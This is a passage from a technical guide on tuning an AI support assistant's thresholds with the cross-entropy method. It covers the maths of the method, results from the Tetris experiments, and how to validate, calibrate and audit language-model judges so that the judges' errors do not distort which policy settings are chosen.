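The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by ℓ, the probability that a draw reaches the cutoff, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In general g is not a normal curve, so the refit picks the normal curve closest to it. De Boer and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler distance, which they also call the cross-entropy:

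D(g, q) = E_g[ln g(θ)] − E_g[ln q(θ; v)],

where E_g is the average over draws from g. The first term does not involve v, so minimising the distance means maximising E_g[ln q(θ; v)]. By the definition of g, this is the same as

(1/ℓ) × E₀[1[S(θ) ≥ γ] × ln q(θ; v)],

where E₀ is the average over draws from the current distribution. The round has just made N such draws, and they provide an estimate. Draws below the cutoff contribute nothing, and 1/ℓ is a constant. The task is then to choose v so as to maximise

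the sum of ln q(θᵢ; v) over the elite settings θᵢ.

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. It selects the distribution under which the elites would have been most probable.

For one normally distributed parameter and m elites, the sum is, apart from a constant,

−m ln σ − [(θ₁ − μ)² + … + (θₘ − μ)²] / (2σ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives μ as the mean of the elites. Doing the same for σ gives σ² as their average squared distance from that mean, with a divisor of m. If each parameter has its own normal curve, ln q is a sum of one such term per parameter, so the same calculation applies to each.

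The rare-event version of the method gives each elite sample an extra weight to correct its estimate for the altered sampling. The optimisation version omits this weight because its starting distribution was an arbitrary choice, so its results don't need to be corrected back to that distribution.

The Kullback-Leibler distance is not symmetric, so its direction affects the fit. D(g, q) grows very large if q gives almost no probability to a region where g has some, so the fitted curve spreads out to cover all the elites. If a is near 0.2 in half of them and near 0.8 in the other half, the fitted mean is 0.5, where there may be no good settings at all. The standard deviation is wide enough that the next round can still draw settings near both groups. In a later round, one group usually supplies most of the elites, sometimes only because more of the draws happened to land there.

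### Selection pressure

Suppose ρ = 0.1 and each refit reproduced g exactly. The first round would keep the top 10% of the starting distribution, and the second would keep the top 10% of that. After five rounds, the elites would be the top 0.1⁵ of the starting distribution, or 1 in 100,000.

De Boer and colleagues' network example, in which the rare event has a probability of about 1.3 in 100,000, comes close to this ideal. With 1,000 draws per round and ρ = 0.1, the cutoff for the shortest route's length rose from 0.575 in the first round to 1.032, 1.502 and 1.917, then reached the target of 2 in the fifth. If all 5,000 draws had come from the original distribution, there would have been only about a 6% chance of finding a shortest route that long.

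Most searches select less sharply than this because a normal curve only approximates g, the elite set is small, and smoothing retains part of the old distribution. A larger ρ also weakens the selection. At ρ = 0.3, five ideal rounds reach about the top 1 in 400, and it takes ten rounds to pass 1 in 100,000.

Five rounds at ρ = 0.1 select roughly the top 1 in 100,000 settings, but the support company has at most 80,601 distinct settings to choose from. The search is therefore about as selective as picking the setting with the highest measured score out of all of them.

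### Choosing N and ρ

De Boer and colleagues base N on the number of quantities the refit estimates, and suggest five to ten draws per quantity for one common class of problem. Two thresholds require two means and two standard deviations, so N would be 20 to 40 draws per round. For ρ, they suggest about 0.01 when the problem size n is 100 or more and about ln(n)/n when it is smaller, which gives 0.35 for n = 2. These rules come from network problems, many of them with yes-or-no choices, so they are only a starting point for thresholds.

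The number of elites, ρN, is also worth checking. Computing the variance of m elites with a divisor of m makes it too small on average, by a factor of (m − 1)/m. With three elites the factor is 2/3, and five unsmoothed rounds would leave 13% of the proper variance. With 30 elites they would leave 84%. The worked round used three elites so that the arithmetic would fit on the page. A real search can use more, because looking up scores in a table is fast. Twenty rounds of 200 settings over 400 requests take 1.6 million lookups, which a laptop can do in a few seconds.

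### Bounds and whole numbers

Thresholds must lie between 0 and 1, with a no larger than b, but a normal distribution is unbounded and can produce values that break these rules. About 2% of draws from the company's starting distribution would have b above 1, and about 8% would have a above b. The simplest remedy is to discard invalid draws and draw again, which works well as long as they are rare.

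Moving each invalid value to the nearest valid one is less satisfactory. It piles up settings exactly on the boundary, and the refit then treats the pile as evidence that the boundary is a good place to search. A cleaner solution is to search over two unrestricted numbers, x and y, and convert them:

a = s(x), b = a + (1 − a) × s(y), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Every draw then satisfies 0 < a < b < 1, and the refit works on x and y. But the search can only approach a boundary, never reach it. If the best policy never passes a request to a person, a should be 0, and x would have to decrease without limit. The company should therefore score the boundary settings separately.

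Some policy parameters are choices or small whole numbers, such as the number of clarifying questions the assistant may ask. For these parameters, the distribution can give each value its own probability, and the maximum-likelihood refit sets that probability to the value's share of the elite set. De Boer and colleagues demonstrate this on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, scoring each guess by the number of positions that match. With 50 draws per round and the best tenth as elites, the search found the string in three rounds.

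After the first round, four of the ten probabilities were exactly 0 or 1. All four were right, but with so few elites a wrong digit could have become fixed in the same way. Without smoothing, it would have stayed wrong because no later draw could contain the alternative. With smoothing at α = 0.7, one round can move a probability of 0.5 no further than 0.85, so the search can still recover.

If a parameter has many ordered values, such as a waiting time in minutes, it is easier to draw from a normal distribution and round the result. The refit should use the unrounded draws, because the standard deviation of the rounded ones drops to zero as soon as all the elites round to the same number.

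### Early collapse

A search has collapsed when its distribution has become too narrow to reach better settings. The simplest case to calculate has one parameter, unlimited draws and a score that keeps rising as the parameter increases. With ρ = 0.1, the elite mean lies 1.755 standard deviations above the old mean, and the elites' standard deviation is 0.411 times the old one. Each step is therefore 0.411 times as long as the step before. If σ is the starting standard deviation, the total distance is

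1.755σ × (1 + 0.411 + 0.411² + …) = 1.755σ / (1 − 0.411) ≈ 2.98σ.

The search stops about three initial standard deviations from its starting point, although better values lie further away. Smoothing does not help, because it shortens each step and slows the narrowing of the sampling distribution by amounts that cancel, so the search takes longer to cover the same distance.

One remedy is to start with a wide distribution. Another is to add a fixed amount, the *noise*, to the variance after each refit, so the distribution never narrows completely. Researchers have studied the second remedy most closely in Tetris.

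### The Tetris experiments

In Tetris, pieces fall one at a time onto a board ten columns wide and usually twenty rows high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. The usual policy computes a weighted sum of a few *features* of each possible placement, such as column heights and the number of covered holes, and picks the placement with the highest total. The weights are the setting, and the score is the average number of rows the policy clears in a game. As in Mannor and colleagues' experiments, a simulator supplied new cases and the score was exactly what the researchers wanted to raise.

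In *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, Szita and Lőrincz (2006) tuned 21 weights this way. They drew 100 sets of weights per round, played one game with each and kept the best ten. Each weight started with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. They tried no noise, a constant noise of 4, and a noise that started near 5 and fell to zero over 50 rounds. The decreasing noise did best, averaging 350,000 rows, give or take 37%. Earlier learning methods with the same kind of features had reached at most about 6,800 rows, according to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017).

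Szita and Lőrincz ran each version only once, because the experiments took a month in total. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, wrote a faster simulator and ran each version ten times.

| Noise added to the variance | Average rows per game reached by the ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 3,000 |
| Constant | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Decreasing | 5,000 to 250,000 |

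The runs without noise collapsed early and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Decreasing noise produced the best single run, at 240,000 rows (again ±37%), but its worst run cleared only about one-fiftieth as many. Thiery and Scherrer conclude that constant noise is more reliable for someone who can do only one run.

Offline tuning on a stored table takes so little compute that a company can do many runs. If ten runs with different random seeds end at very different scores, some of them have collapsed. The noise must suit the scale of the parameters. In Tetris, a noise of 4 was 4% of the starting variance. For the support assistant's thresholds, the same share is 0.0009, which keeps each standard deviation at 0.03 or more. With constant noise the distribution never narrows to a point, so the search needs a fixed number of rounds or a stopping rule based on the score.

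Thiery and Scherrer then changed the features. The best Tetris policy at the time was by Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average player who had chosen six features and set their weights by trial and error. His policy cleared an average of 5.2 million rows on the simplified version of the game that most researchers use. Thiery and Scherrer tuned the weights on his features using the cross-entropy method with constant noise, then added two features of their own: how deeply the holes are buried and how many rows contain a hole.

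| Features | How the weights were set | Average rows per game (±20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dellacherie's six | By hand | 5.2 million |
| Dellacherie's six | Cross-entropy search | 17 million |
| Dellacherie's six and the older set | Cross-entropy search | 20 million |
| Dellacherie's six and the two new ones | Cross-entropy search | 35 million |
| All 28 | Cross-entropy search | 36 million |

Tuning roughly tripled the score of Dellacherie's policy. Replacing the older features with his raised the tuned score about a hundredfold, from between 100,000 and 200,000 rows to 17 million. The choice of features therefore mattered far more than how well the search set their weights. Twenty extra weights brought no clear gain over the eight-feature policy, and the search needed more rounds to tune them.

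The margins in the table account for variation between games but not between runs of the search, because Thiery and Scherrer could run the search only once per feature set. They picked their final policies from high points on the learning curves, then scored them again on 100 new games. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, later scored two of these policies over 10,000 games. The 28-feature policy again averaged 36 million, and the eight-feature policy averaged 31 million instead of 35 million, which is within the stated margin. Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Algorta and Şimşek warn that small differences in how researchers program the game cause very large differences in scores. Their table also says that Szita and Lőrincz used Dellacherie's features, but Thiery and Scherrer, who repeated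 the experiment, and Gabillon and colleagues both say that Szita and Lőrincz used the older set.

A tuned policy can also fit its tuning conditions closely. Gabillon and colleagues used a different search method to tune one policy on a ten-row board and another on a twenty-row board. The policy tuned on the small board cleared an average of 5,000 rows there and 29 million on the large board. The policy tuned on the large board averaged 4,300 on the small board and 51 million on the large one.

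Thiery and Scherrer proposed having every candidate play the same small set of stored games instead of random ones, which would make comparisons more reliable. This resembles offline tuning. They noted that the stored games would have to represent all possible games, and they did not test the idea.

The method has also worked on rule-based policies. In *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, Szita and Lőrincz used it to tune a Pac-Man player that beat a hand-made policy and came near the scores of average human players.

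### How elite selection favours risk

Tetris scores vary so much that one lucky game can put a mediocre policy among the elites. Selection depends on how often a candidate's score passes the cutoff, and high variance can help it pass as well as a high average. If the cutoff is 0.75, a setting that always scores 0.70 never becomes an elite, but one that averages 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.05 becomes an elite about 8% of the time, despite its lower average.

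*Follow the Winners*, the October 2026 paper on fine-tuning language-model agents, calculates the size of this effect. Its method selects recorded attempts at a task, whereas offline tuning selects policy settings. The method stores recent attempts, repeatedly draws a few at random, keeps the best and trains the model to make those more likely. Of the two standard alternatives, PPO requires training a second model to predict scores, and GRPO requires several attempts from an identical starting point, which is hard to arrange when an agent works on a live system.

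The calculation assumes that the stored scores follow a normal curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Consider an attempt whose score has mean μ and random noise with standard deviation σ. Selection treats it like a noiseless attempt with score μ + R, where

R ≈ (μ − t) × (σ₀s / √(σ² + σ₀²s²) − 1).

Here t is the average cutoff and σ₀s is the cutoff's standard deviation. The second factor is negative whenever there is noise. R is therefore positive when an attempt's mean is below the cutoff, so noise improves its chances, and negative when the mean is above it.

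When the method keeps the best one of every four attempts, t = μ₀ + 0.85σ₀ and s = 0.75. Let the stored scores have mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.10, and take an attempt with mean 0.70 and noise of 0.10. The cutoff is 0.785, so

R = (0.70 − 0.785) × (0.075 / 0.125 − 1) = 0.034.

In selection, the attempt is effectively worth 0.734. If the method keeps three of every four attempts, the cutoff falls to 0.615 and the attempt's effective worth falls to 0.666.

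An experiment in *Follow the Winners* gave a learner two options. One had an average reward of 10 with little variation. The other had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation that the researchers raised in steps to more than 30,000. When the method kept one attempt in four, the learner ended up choosing the second option once its rewards varied enough. Keeping three in four largely prevented this.

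Gentle selection can also fail by keeping unsuccessful attempts. In the Sokoban box puzzle, where an attempt essentially either succeeds or fails, keeping one or two attempts out of five worked about as well as PPO and GRPO. With three, the success rate peaked near 40% and then fell to zero. If fewer than three of the five attempts succeed, failures fill the remaining places and the model learns to imitate them. At a success rate of 40%, this happens in about 68% of draws. When the method keeps only one attempt, it keeps a failure only if all five failed, which happens in about 8% of draws.

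On a test in which the model answers questions with a search tool, the method scored 35.5%, compared with 32.5% for PPO and 33.6% for GRPO. The PPO and GRPO scores come from an earlier publication, so small differences in set-up could explain the gap, and *Follow the Winners* claims only to match those two methods.

The risk effect also applies to policy tuning if the same setting can score differently each time it is tested, either because the environment or the judge behaves randomly or because each setting is scored on a fresh sample of episodes. Averaging several runs per setting reduces this noise. The company's fixed table doesn't have this noise, but any wrong score in it stays wrong in every round.

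The search also needs a rule for ties at the elite cutoff. With 20 episodes, each judged pass or fail, S can take only 21 values, so many settings may share the cutoff score. Keeping all of them enlarges the elite set and weakens the selection, while choosing among them at random keeps ρ constant.

### When another search works better

If the policy has only two thresholds, the company should score every distinct setting. This is guaranteed to find the highest measured score, and it also shows whether settings near the best one score about as well or much worse. Three parameters with 50 values each make 125,000 combinations, which is still manageable if scores come from a table, but larger policies need a search.

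*Random search* draws every setting from the starting distribution and keeps the best. After 299 draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 1% of that distribution, however many parameters there are. Random search cannot collapse, and all its draws can run at once. But it is poor at finding rarer settings. A 95% chance of reaching the top 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 draws. Random search is still a good check on the cross-entropy method. If it does as well with the same number of draws, the cross-entropy method either collapsed or wasn't needed.

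*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also draws settings from a normal distribution, but it learns the full covariance matrix. Thiery and Scherrer point out that a search with separate variances can only stretch its distribution along the parameter axes, while CMA-ES can stretch it in any direction. This helps when parameters interact, as a and b seemed to in the worked round. However, CMA-ES has more to estimate. For 21 parameters, the matrix has 231 distinct entries, compared with 21 separate variances. The extra flexibility brought no visible gain in Tetris. Algorta and Şimşek report that Amine Boumaza reached 35 million rows with CMA-ES in 2009, the same as Thiery and Scherrer. A good choice of parameters can sometimes make the full matrix unnecessary. If the company searched over a and the width b − a instead of a and b, separate variances would preserve the pattern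 in the elite set.

Other methods learn from individual decisions as well as from total scores. Gabillon and colleagues sampled board positions, tried every placement in each and simulated a few moves ahead to estimate its value. They then used CMA-ES to find weights that selected the better placements in those stored positions, so testing new weights required no new games. On the large board, their method averaged 21 million rows after 256 million simulated moves, while the cross-entropy method needed 1.7 billion moves to reach 20 million rows. With the older features on a small board, however, the two methods used the same number of moves and did about equally well. A company with a complete score table would gain little, because it already tests settings without new simulations.

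*Bayesian optimisation* suits cases where every score is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries the setting where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. Suppose the thresholds apply again after each customer reply, so that the company has to re-run and re-judge all 400 episodes for every setting, at three cents an episode. One score then costs $12. A cross-entropy search with 20 rounds of 50 settings would cost $12,000, and 50 well-chosen settings would cost $600. The usual models represent the score as a smooth function of the parameters. A threshold policy's score changes in jumps, but a smooth model can still be useful because the jumps are small. When a threshold crosses a single request, the average over 400 requests changes by at most 0.0025.

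## What the judge must get right

The cross-entropy search uses measured scores only to rank the settings. In the worked round above, subtracting 0.2 from all ten scores, halving them or squaring them would leave the same three settings on top, and the refit would again move to (0.295, 0.63). A judge can therefore score far too high and still be useful. If it adds 0.2 to every setting's score, the company will overestimate how well its assistant works but choose the same thresholds.

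Some ranking mistakes are harmless too. Swapping the ninth and tenth settings in that round changes nothing, because neither is near the elite cutoff. The order matters around the cutoff in each round and among the best few settings at the end. The comparisons at the end are the hardest, because good settings tend to have similar true values.

### Why single scores need an even scale

This tolerance does not extend to the scores of single episodes. Suppose the log has two requests. One setting scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.9 on the first and 0.0 on the second. The first setting wins, with an average of 0.50 against 0.45. If a second judge reports the squares of these scores, it still ranks any two outcomes the same way, but the averages become 0.25 and 0.405, and the other setting wins.

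A judge's scale is guaranteed to preserve the order of averages only if it differs from the true scale by no more than a constant shift and a constant positive multiplier. So a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 must be worth as much to the company as a rise from 0.7 to 0.9. Language-model judges often use their scales unevenly. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and it tied half of the pairs it was supposed to separate. The same judge ordered outcomes more accurately when it compared them directly.

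The company could also have the judge compare each outcome with what the current policy did on the same request, and S would be the share of wins. But a win rate counts a slight improvement as much as a rescued customer, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often pick a winner even when their own average scores differ little.

A simple check is to convert the verdicts into numbers in more than one way. Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares two models' answers, counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, scored its verdicts both that way and with equal steps between them, and reached the same conclusions. If the company's best setting changes with the spacing, somebody has to decide how much more a strong preference should count than a slight one.

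### Three parts of the measured score

A setting's measured score can differ from its true value for two reasons:

S(θ) = V(θ) + G(θ) + ε(θ).

G(θ) is the systematic judge error, averaged over the cases the system will meet:

G(θ) = E[J(o(x, θ)) − u(x, θ)],

where o(x, θ) is the outcome of case x under setting θ. The random error, ε(θ), comes from the accidents of which 400 requests are in the log and from any randomness in the judge. This split assumes that replay produces the right outcomes. If a simulator is consistently wrong, its error adds to G.

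For two settings A and B,

S(A) − S(B) = [V(A) − V(B)] + [G(A) − G(B)] + [ε(A) − ε(B)].

If G is the same for both settings, it cancels. If it differs, the judge can reverse their order, and a longer log does not fix this because it shrinks only ε. Picking the best of many settings also favours those with lucky values of ε. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the same relation for studies that compare a model's behaviour under different prompts. Epidemiologists have known since the 1950s that a medical test distorts the comparison between two groups if it errs more often in one than in the other.

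### When the judge's errors depend on the setting

Suppose setting A truly succeeds on 70% of requests and setting B on 66%. The judge marks each outcome as a pass or a fail. It passes 90% of successes under both settings, but it also passes 20% of A's failures and 40% of B's. This could happen if B answers more requests itself. More of its failures would then be fluent wrong answers, while more of A's would be needless questions that are easy to spot.

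| Per 1,000 requests | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 700 | 660 |
| Successes that the judge passes | 630 | 594 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 60 | 136 |
| Reported success rate | 69% | 73% |

The judge scores B four points above A, when B is actually four points worse. Its verdicts are right 83% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show that the ranking is reversed. A smaller difference in error rates would still be enough to hide A's lead, which would disappear from the judge's scores if it passed just over 28% of B's failures.

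A judge is much less dangerous if its error rates are the same for every setting. Let q be the share of successes it passes, f the share of failures it passes, and p the true success rate. The reported rate is then f + (q − f)p, which rises with p as long as q is larger than f. If both settings had A's error rates, a true lead of four points would appear as 2.8 points. The order would still be right, but the company would need more episodes to see the lead.

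The same equation gives a correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate − f) / (q − f).

For A this gives (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 70%, which is correct. But if the company measured q and f only on A's outcomes and used them for B too, B's corrected rate would be (0.73 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 76%, which is further from the truth than the raw 73%. B's own error rates would give (0.73 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 66%.

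Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. They add confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in q and f. The correction remains valid if the share of successes changes between data sets, provided that q and f stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible because the same judge, with the same instructions, scores both data sets. Setting B shows that this assumption may not hold when the data sets contain different kinds of failure.

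Correcting one model's scores with the judge's error rates on another also fails on real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models answer multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen increased Gemma's false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

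Using each model's own error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by q − f, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so it greatly magnified small errors in the estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting q − f for each model, and how much it differs between them, before trusting any correction. The correction can still be wrong when these diagnostics look acceptable, as they did on mathematics questions. The two models were almost equally accurate there, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

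*Prediction-powered inference* did better in both subjects. It starts from the human labels for a setting and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which outcomes people labelled:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average judge score on all outcomes − average judge score on the labelled ones).

Suppose people label 100 of B's outcomes and find 68 successes, while the judge passes 75 of those 100 and 73% of all B's outcomes. The judge's figures suggest that the labelled sample was slightly easier than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.68 + (0.73 − 0.75), or 0.66. A refined version sets λ from the data so that a poor judge has little influence. In Fiedler's biology test, this version put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 4.8.

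Sometimes it is better to leave the judge out. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For every one, using a fixed number of human labels to correct the judge would have given a less precise estimate than averaging the labels. On an easier benchmark, correcting the judge was the better use of the labels.

### Labelling outcomes from several settings

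The company can measure G(θ) only by having people score some of the outcomes that the judge has scored. Outcomes in the log are the easiest to get labels for, but they all come from the old thresholds. To find an error that depends on the setting, the company needs labels from settings that behave differently, preferably on the same requests, so that differences between requests don't affect the comparison.

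Crayton's study shows how a single accuracy figure can hide variation in a scorer's error rate. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six different prompts, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had a high F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.916 out of 1. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though the sample was too small to establish that the true rates differed.

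The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under a prompt that expressed certainty than under a neutral one. A second rater, scoring the same responses, found 2.3 points more. The scorer's difference was therefore 7.0 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Both raters were language models, so the study shows that two automatic evaluators can disagree about a comparison, but not which one people would agree with.

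The choice of cases also affects how well a judge scores. When Crayton's sample deliberately included many difficult responses, the same scorer's F1 fell to 0.669. Hard cases are useful for finding out how a judge fails, but estimating how often it fails requires a random sample.

The judge's agreement with people should also be compared with a baseline, which is how often two people agree with each other. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of 39,716 comparisons. Human preferences are noisy too, so this figure is hard to interpret on its own. The company should have two people label some of the same outcomes to measure this baseline.

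A second language model is a poor substitute for those people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models the twelve cases that one judge got wrong most confidently on each of several test sets. On all but one set, 30 to 36 of the models' 36 verdicts repeated the judge's error, compared with an expected 14 to 20. One possible explanation is that the human labels departed from the written criterion while all the judges followed it. If so, the criterion needs as much attention as the judges.

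### Accuracy where the settings differ

The settings (0.30, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.65) treat a request differently only if its confidence lies between 0.60 and 0.65. If confidence values are evenly spread, about 20 of the 400 requests fall in that range. The other 380 add the same amount to both scores, so the judge's accuracy on them doesn't affect which setting scores higher.

Those 20 requests may well be harder to judge than most, because the assistant was unsure about them. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous cases, which produced 359 of their 406 errors. A judge can score well on the whole log but do little better than chance on the requests that determine which of two good settings is chosen. The company should report agreement separately for each action and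 for each confidence band around the thresholds.

It should also report both kinds of error, because judges differ in which they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar also refused to judge many of the worst responses. If the company left such refusals out of the average, a setting could score higher by producing outcomes so bad that the judge refuses to score them.

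False alarms matter more as the settings improve, because true failures become rarer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into records of medical decisions. If 5% of actions were faulty, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, but if 1% were faulty, only 25% would be. Late in a search, many of the failures a judge reports may therefore be false alarms. Reliability also varied with the type of error. The medically trained MedGemma 27B did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, particularly on medication doses.

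### Repeatability

The same judge can give different scores to the same outcome. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of answers three times at temperature zero. The total score moved by about one point out of 100, but on average 21% of the individual verdicts changed between runs. Between the first two runs, 56 verdicts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out. But one point was enough to move a model from 11th place on the leaderboard to 7th and back.

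Other judges vary less between runs. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, total scores varied by at most 0.0017 over five runs, and 86–90% of answers received the same score every time. This variation is best measured against the gaps between the candidates' scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, variation between runs was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

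Picking a winner from a few noisy scores is particularly unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined a system that produces eight successive versions of a table and uses a judge to pick the best. When the judge scored the versions three times, the same version, or the same tied versions, came top every time for only 41% of tables. The support company averages over 400 requests, which helps a great deal, but its stored scores still contain random error. Scoring everything a second time would show whether the leading settings keep their ranks.

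High repeatability does not establish accuracy, because a judge that cannot tell two answers apart may consistently call them a tie. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6% of verdicts changed on a rerun, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives the most complete published procedure for calibrating a judge and checking the result. Landesberg and Narayan collected 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had five policies respond to each: Llama 3.3 70B, an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one that deliberately gave poor, confusing answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the scores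 they treated as the truth, and they call it the oracle.

Ranking policies requires only that the judge's errors don't change the policies' order. However, reporting a policy's actual value, or comparing that value with a fixed standard, requires the judge's errors to average to zero for that policy.

*Calibration* converts judge scores into expected oracle scores, using a small sample of the first policy's responses that have both scores. The basic method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge score rises. Suppose four responses have judge scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and oracle scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle two oracle scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The calibrated scores are 0.4, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.9, which have the same mean as the oracle scores. With enough labels, this corrects an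 uneven scale such as the squared scores above. A fuller version also accounts for response length, because judges often favour long answers.

Calibration cannot correct an error that depends on the policy, since the same judge score may then correspond to different oracle scores under different policies. Landesberg and Narayan therefore add an *audit*. For each new policy, they obtain oracle scores for a small sample (they suggest 50 to 200 labels), subtract the calibrated scores and test whether the average difference is zero. If a policy fails, the user should recalibrate with labels from that policy or decline to report its value.

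The copy, the modified prompt and the larger model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed because its calibrated score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan report that this error did not change the policy's rank, but a much smaller one could reverse the ranking of two settings whose true values differ by 0.04. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 even after calibration. The support company should therefore be wary of using the same model as both assistant and judge.

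The benchmark compared 13 methods across different numbers of prompts and labels. These are the averages for five of them:

| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error in a policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| New responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| New responses, calibrated scores | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| New responses, calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Reweighted log | 38.3% | 0.160 |
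| Reweighted log, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |

The typical errors exclude the unhelpful policy. Basic calibration made the values far more accurate but hardly improved the ranking, which was already good. Most of the improvement in ranking came from including length. With about 5,000 prompts and oracle scores for 5% of them, the calibrated method ordered 99% of pairs correctly, at one fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with the oracle. Calibration mattered even more for the confidence intervals. Intervals based on raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

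The method in the last row of the table estimates values about as accurately as the calibrated methods, but it ranks policies no better than chance. Stabilising the weights pulls them towards 1, which probably gives every policy nearly the same value as the policy that produced the log. A search for better policy parameters needs a good ranking, even if the values are wrong.

Stabilising had also raised the effective sample size above 80%, so the log would have looked adequate by that check alone. Landesberg and Narayan propose a second check, the share of logged responses that are typical of the new policy, and advise against relying on the log if it is below 70%. The identical copy reached 80%, but the other three policies reached only 19–49%. The 70% threshold suits a log of about 5,000 responses and differences of about 0.02. It also applies to free text, where two policies rarely produce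 the same response, whereas a log can cover a choice among three actions much more easily. Inaccurate probabilities may also explain part of the failure, since even the identical copy had an effective sample size of only 26% before stabilising.

In a further test on 9,999 pairs of answers, calibration had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend. But when 30% or 70% of the labelled sample was positive, compared with about 51% of the test data, calibration was off by 0.14, while the other correction stayed within 0.007. Tuning can create this kind of mismatch, because a successful search raises the share of successes above what it was in the log.

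These results show that a cheap language model can stand in for an expensive one. However, GPT-5's scores may have errors of their own, and no people took part in the main benchmark. The benchmark's policies were also easier to tell apart than policies with neighbouring thresholds would be, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy.

### Settings that nobody has labelled

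Even 50 labels per setting would be too many for a search that tries hundreds of settings. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) addresses a similar problem, ranking a new model that people have never scored. It uses older models, which have both human and judge scores, to learn how each judge's errors vary with response features such as length and formatting, then accounts for those errors when judging the new model. This works only if the features capture what misleads the judge.

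Every setting draws on the same three columns of outcomes, so the support company can use a simpler method and have people label a random sample from each column to estimate the judge's average error there. Suppose the judge overrates answers by 0.08 and questions by 0.02, and scores handovers correctly. The systematic error is then 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.038 for a setting that answers 40% of requests and asks about 30%, and 0.060 for one that answers 70% and asks about 20%. This difference favours the second setting by 0.022, which is more than the 0.017 that separated the best setting in the worked round from the first one outside the elite set.

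Column averages may still be too coarse. The judge may score confident, correct answers accurately and overrate only those the assistant should not have given. Lowering b would then add mostly overrated answers, so the company should divide each column into bands of confidence and collect labels from every band.

Once the search has found a few promising settings, the company may want more labels for them. Most prediction-powered methods assume that the choice of what to label did not depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) allows that choice to depend on earlier human preferences, but its method ranks models from pairwise comparisons, so the company would have to ask people which of two settings handled a request better.

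## Overfitting the logged episodes

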